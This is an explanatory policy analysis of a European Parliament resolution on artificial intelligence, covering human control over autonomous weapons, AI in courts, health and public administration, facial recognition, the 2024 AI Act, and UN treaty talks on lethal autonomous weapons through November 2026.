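### Whether a power to abort is enough

Experts disagree about where supervision belongs on the scale between human control and autonomy. At UN talks in 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, the French brigadier Patrick Bezombes ranked automated systems from most to least human command as teleoperated, supervised, semiautonomous and autonomous. On the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, a program that selects the target and gives a person limited time to veto it comes fourth, next to full autonomy. The two may not have meant quite the same thing by supervision.

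The best argument for requiring only that a human can abort an attack, not approve it first, comes from defence against fast weapons. A ship's crew could die if someone had to approve each interception. Paragraph 27 may allow this exception, because members wrote of lethal action, and destroying an incoming missile need not kill anyone. The argument is much weaker for a munition that seeks out vehicles with people inside.

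Critics say that a veto can become a formality. A person who has seen the software succeed a hundred times tends to trust it the next time, and a short deadline leaves no time to question it. *Meaningful Human Control as an* (2022) expresses this worry in a chapter heading, "Last resort as legal use but with meaningless control". Members' own standard in paragraph 26 also suggests that a veto is not enough, since the operator needs more than the ability to break off an attack.

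Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who adapt Sharkey's scale, do not think one level of human control suits every weapon. They ask whether control works as a fail-safe, keeps someone accountable and leaves moral decisions to moral agents. The power to abort an attack can work as a fail-safe if the operator has enough time. It does less for accountability, because the operator can blame the software or the time limit, and very little for moral agency, because the software has already selected the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task determine the kind of shared control that the law would require.

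Members could have set such rules through paragraph 37, which would require each state to write down in advance when it may use LAWS. A state could allow supervised mode against warships at sea, forbid it in towns and limit how many munitions one operator may watch. But members left the content to the states, which do not agree on it. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* finds that European governments all want humans to retain the capacity for legal judgement over lethal force, but differ in how much autonomy they will tolerate. Even the adopted Polish text varies its adjective for what English speakers call "meaningful" control, using *znacząca* (significant) in paragraph 27, *istotna* (essential) in paragraph 35 and *skuteczna* (effective) in paragraph 41.

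## What it says about civil state power, and what followed

In paragraphs 51 to 76, members applied the idea behind the military clauses to civil state authority: software may advise, but a person decides.

### Judges, doctors and officials

Members were fairly hopeful about AI in the courts. They welcomed the prospect of faster proceedings (paragraph 67) and thought AI might improve data analysis and the protection of victims (69). But a human must make every final decision, including sentencing (92). The official in charge may depart from the system's proposal when the details of the case require it, and everyone keeps the right to contact a human official (73).

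The narrower duty to give reasons, in paragraph 92, applies only when a court uses evidence that AI technologies helped to produce. It doesn't cover a judge who relies on a program's summary of earlier cases, although national law often requires reasons anyway. A judge can also accept a program's conclusion and find arguments for it afterwards, but a higher court can still test the written reasons.

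Although the resolution's title excludes criminal justice, some of its paragraphs cover it. Wahl (2021), in *EP Input on AI*, noted that the resolution does not focus on criminal justice but makes several statements about justice in general. Paragraph 70 lists principles for AI in criminal justice, and in paragraph 68 members left open whether law enforcement bodies may delegate part of a decision to AI if a human controls the outcome.

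In health, members listed uses from diagnostic software and robot-assisted surgery to social robots for older people (63). They wanted patients to have equal access to treatment and doctors to remain free to depart from a system's advice, while staying responsible for every decision (65). This protects patients from a hospital that blames the machine, but doctors will have to explain themselves if they override a correct recommendation and are also responsible if they follow a wrong one. If hospitals or insurers treat the system's advice as the normal standard of care, doctors will usually be safer following it, even though they are formally free not to.

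Paragraph 58 sets out the most specific rights. When a public authority bases a decision on an AI system's output, it should tell the person concerned. That person should be able to appeal and have the appeal decided without AI. A benefits office would have to pay for enough trained staff to reconsider cases by hand, but an appeal decided by the same software may well repeat the same mistake.

Paragraph 58 has a fault like the one in paragraph 7. It provides that people should quickly receive "the information referred to in the preceding paragraph", but the preceding paragraph is about cybersecurity and describes no such information. The fault appears in the official Bulgarian text, the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021). Members probably meant an explanation of the decision, since in paragraph 62 they asked for explainable algorithms and for impact assessments before public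 bodies deploy AI. Paragraphs 53 and 71 contain nearly the same request as each other, that governments assess the risks before automating activities such as the administration of justice.

### Scoring, deepfakes and private power

Members were stricter about uses they thought threatened whole populations. They called for an explicit ban on mass social scoring (monitoring and rating citizens) when public authorities use it to restrict people's rights (72). They also wanted to require makers of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound, to label them as not genuine, and to set strict limits on the use of deepfakes in elections (76). Labels would help with honest satire and advertising, but someone who forges a video for blackmail is unlikely to label it, which may be why members also asked for research into countermeasures.

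In paragraph 51, which contains Lebreton's warning about private power, Parliament said member states should reduce their dependence on foreign data and make sure that powerful companies with the most advanced AI do not challenge or even replace public authority, especially companies that belong to a non-EU country. The worry is reasonable, because a ministry that runs its tax or health system on one supplier's model may find it hard to refuse that supplier's terms, even if an official signs every decision. But Parliament proposed no test for when dependence becomes too great. It also wanted governments to act without significantly breaching market rules, which limits how far a state can favour domestic suppliers.

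### Facial recognition, from a possible pause to a partial ban

In the civil liberties committee (LIBE), amendment 57 would have asked the EU to consider an absolute ban on facial recognition in public spaces. The adopted text is much weaker. In paragraph 56, members invited the Commission "to assess the consequences of a moratorium", as quoted in Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*, and to consider one only if the results supported it.

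That moratorium would have covered public authorities in public spaces, premises for education and health care, and the police in partly public places such as airports. It would not have applied to a shop that scanned its customers. It would have lasted until technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, results were free of bias and discrimination, and strict safeguards prevented misuse.

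These conditions show the main disagreement between supporters of a pause and supporters of a ban. A pause makes sense if the problem with facial recognition is that it misidentifies people, and some groups more than others, because engineers may be able to fix that. But if the problem is that the police can follow anyone through a city, a more accurate system makes it worse. The condition about safeguards partly answers this objection, but it still assumes that some form of mass identification is acceptable.

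Parliament soon moved towards the second view. On 6 October 2021, Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) reported a vote of 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, for a report on AI in policing and criminal justice by the Bulgarian socialist Petar Vitanov. Members now wanted a permanent ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. They kept part of the earlier approach, since the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* still includes the condition about technical standards.

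In June 2023 Parliament adopted its position for negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, with EU governments. The position included a full ban on AI for biometric surveillance. *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (Law Society of Ireland, 2023) gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote was on the whole position, so it does not measure support for the ban alone.

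The governments wanted exceptions for the police and largely got them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits live remote facial recognition by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act sets conditions on searches of recorded footage but does not impose a general prohibition on them. It is stricter than paragraph 56 in that its prohibition did not depend on another assessment, but looser in that the exceptions apply however biased or accurate the technology is.

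### The civil demands beside the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used by courts, benefits offices and hospitals. The table compares the resolution with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand in the resolution | What the AI Act provides | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans make final decisions in court (§§ 69, 92) | Tools that help judges apply the law are high-risk; a recital reserves the final decision for humans | Partly met |
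| Doctors may depart from the system's advice (§ 65) | The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override it | Partly met |
| Authorities tell people about AI-based decisions (§ 58) | Applies to listed high-risk systems | Partly met |
| People may have an appeal decided without AI (§ 58) | A right to an explanation, but not to an appeal without AI | Unmet |
| Public bodies assess the impact first (§ 62) | Applies to most listed high-risk systems | Partly met |
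| A ban on mass social scoring by authorities (§ 72) | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm, by public bodies and companies | Met in substance |
| Labels on deepfakes and limits in elections (§ 76) | Professional users must disclose deepfakes; no special limit in elections | Partly met |
| A possible pause on facial recognition (§ 56) | Bans live police use in public, with exceptions | Partly met |
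| Private AI companies do not displace the state (§ 51) | No corresponding rule | Unmet |

The courts are the most doubtful case. A recital helps judges interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself, and no article of the Act expressly forbids a state from automating a judgment. The articles on human oversight allow a judge to reject a program's suggestion, but whether the judge has the time and confidence to do so depends on the court.

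The Act is also weaker than paragraph 58 on appeals. Someone who loses a benefit because of a high-risk system can ask the authority to explain the system's role, which may help in writing an appeal. EU data protection law adds a right to human intervention, but mainly when a decision is fully automated. That right can be harder to claim when an official signs whatever the software recommends, although courts may look at whether the official really made the decision.

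The AI Act's prohibitions on social scoring and live facial recognition took effect in February 2025, but most of its duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts and benefits, because the necessary technical standards were late.

The overlap does not mean that the resolution caused these rules. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, only three months after the vote, and both the Commission's White Paper and Parliament's formal request for legislation predated the resolution. Lebreton's report may have somewhat increased support for ideas already in circulation, but there is no evidence that any of its clauses became law.

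### Military AI under EU law

Members had asked for a common legal framework that included military AI. The Commission's proposal, published eleven weeks before its formal reply to the resolution (SP(2021)223), left out systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In practice, the Commission had turned down the request before it replied.

The final Act widened the exclusion to defence and national security. It exempts systems that armies, intelligence services or their contractors use exclusively for those purposes, so the exemption also limits the civil rules. For example, the Act's prohibition does not apply to an intelligence service that uses facial recognition for national security, but it does apply if the police borrow such a system from the army for ordinary crime.

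The Act's recitals cite the member states' responsibility for national security. They also say that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, but states have not agreed on such a framework.

The rules of the European Defence Fund are the clearest case of EU law containing something close to one of the resolution's military demands. In paragraph 41, members welcomed the earlier agreement between Parliament and the governments not to use the fund for lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. The regulation that set up the fund, adopted in April 2021, contains that exclusion.

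The regulation's exclusion refers to strikes against humans, so it does not clearly cover a weapon that attacks only radars or uncrewed vehicles. The regulation also requires only that human control be possible, so the loitering munition with three modes could qualify for EU money because it has an approval mode, even though an army could later switch it to locked mode. Countermeasures against such weapons can also receive funding.

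The exclusion also does not restrict what governments develop with their own money, and in paragraph 55 members called for more investment in European AI for defence. The fund's regulation covers the years up to 2027, so to keep the exclusion, Parliament and the governments will have to include it again in the regulation's replacement.

### The common position that Parliament wanted

In paragraph 35, members asked the EU's foreign policy chief, the member states and the European Council to urgently adopt a common position that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. A formal common position would oblige every government to align its national policy with it. The governments do not appear to have adopted one.

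EU members do agree on joint statements. In 2025 the European Union told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it "especially welcomes" the work of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons. A government can welcome that work whether it wants a treaty or only guidelines. Some members have gone further than the joint statement. In November 2026 Austria, Belgium and Ireland, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, proposed treaty negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The other 24 EU members may have supported the idea without sponsoring it, but if all 27 had shared a negotiating position, three of them would not normally have needed to sponsor the proposal without the rest.

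Parliament had also wanted the EU to "take the lead" on global rules, but the EU is only an observer in the CCW. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that, before the November conference, diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers speak. A common position would not have solved this problem, but the 27 member governments could have repeated the same demand from their own seats.

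### The treaty talks up to November 2026

Most states now support some form of international rules. According to Stop Killer Robots, 161 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. In 2025, 156 states backed another, which called on the CCW states to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). These resolutions put pressure on governments but do not bind them, and states that voted for further work in the CCW do not necessarily support a ban.

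The draft came from the CCW's expert group. In 2023 states told the group to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let opponents of a treaty take part without accepting one. The Dutch chair then revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from it, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

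The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Dutch foreign minister called it an important step in regulating the weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Critics thought the group had conceded too much to reach agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the report as heavily watered down. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but it gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

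At the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, supporters proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). Løvold recounts that over the last two days, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

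The states agreed to develop the instrument by consensus within two years, and left open whether it would be binding. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Stop Killer Robots saw it as a delay that put civilians at risk. The agreement gives the talks a deadline and an instrument to produce, which they lacked in 2021. But it falls well short of the legally binding instrument Parliament requested in paragraph 49, and any of the 128 states parties can still veto whatever instrument the talks produce.

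Lebreton's alternative to a ban, rules on how armies use the weapons, met much the same resistance, because Russia would not accept even a mention of restrictions. Farge reported that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for a process outside the CCW. Those states would probably have to proceed without the United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons many of them most want to restrain, and hope that a treaty would eventually make those weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies.
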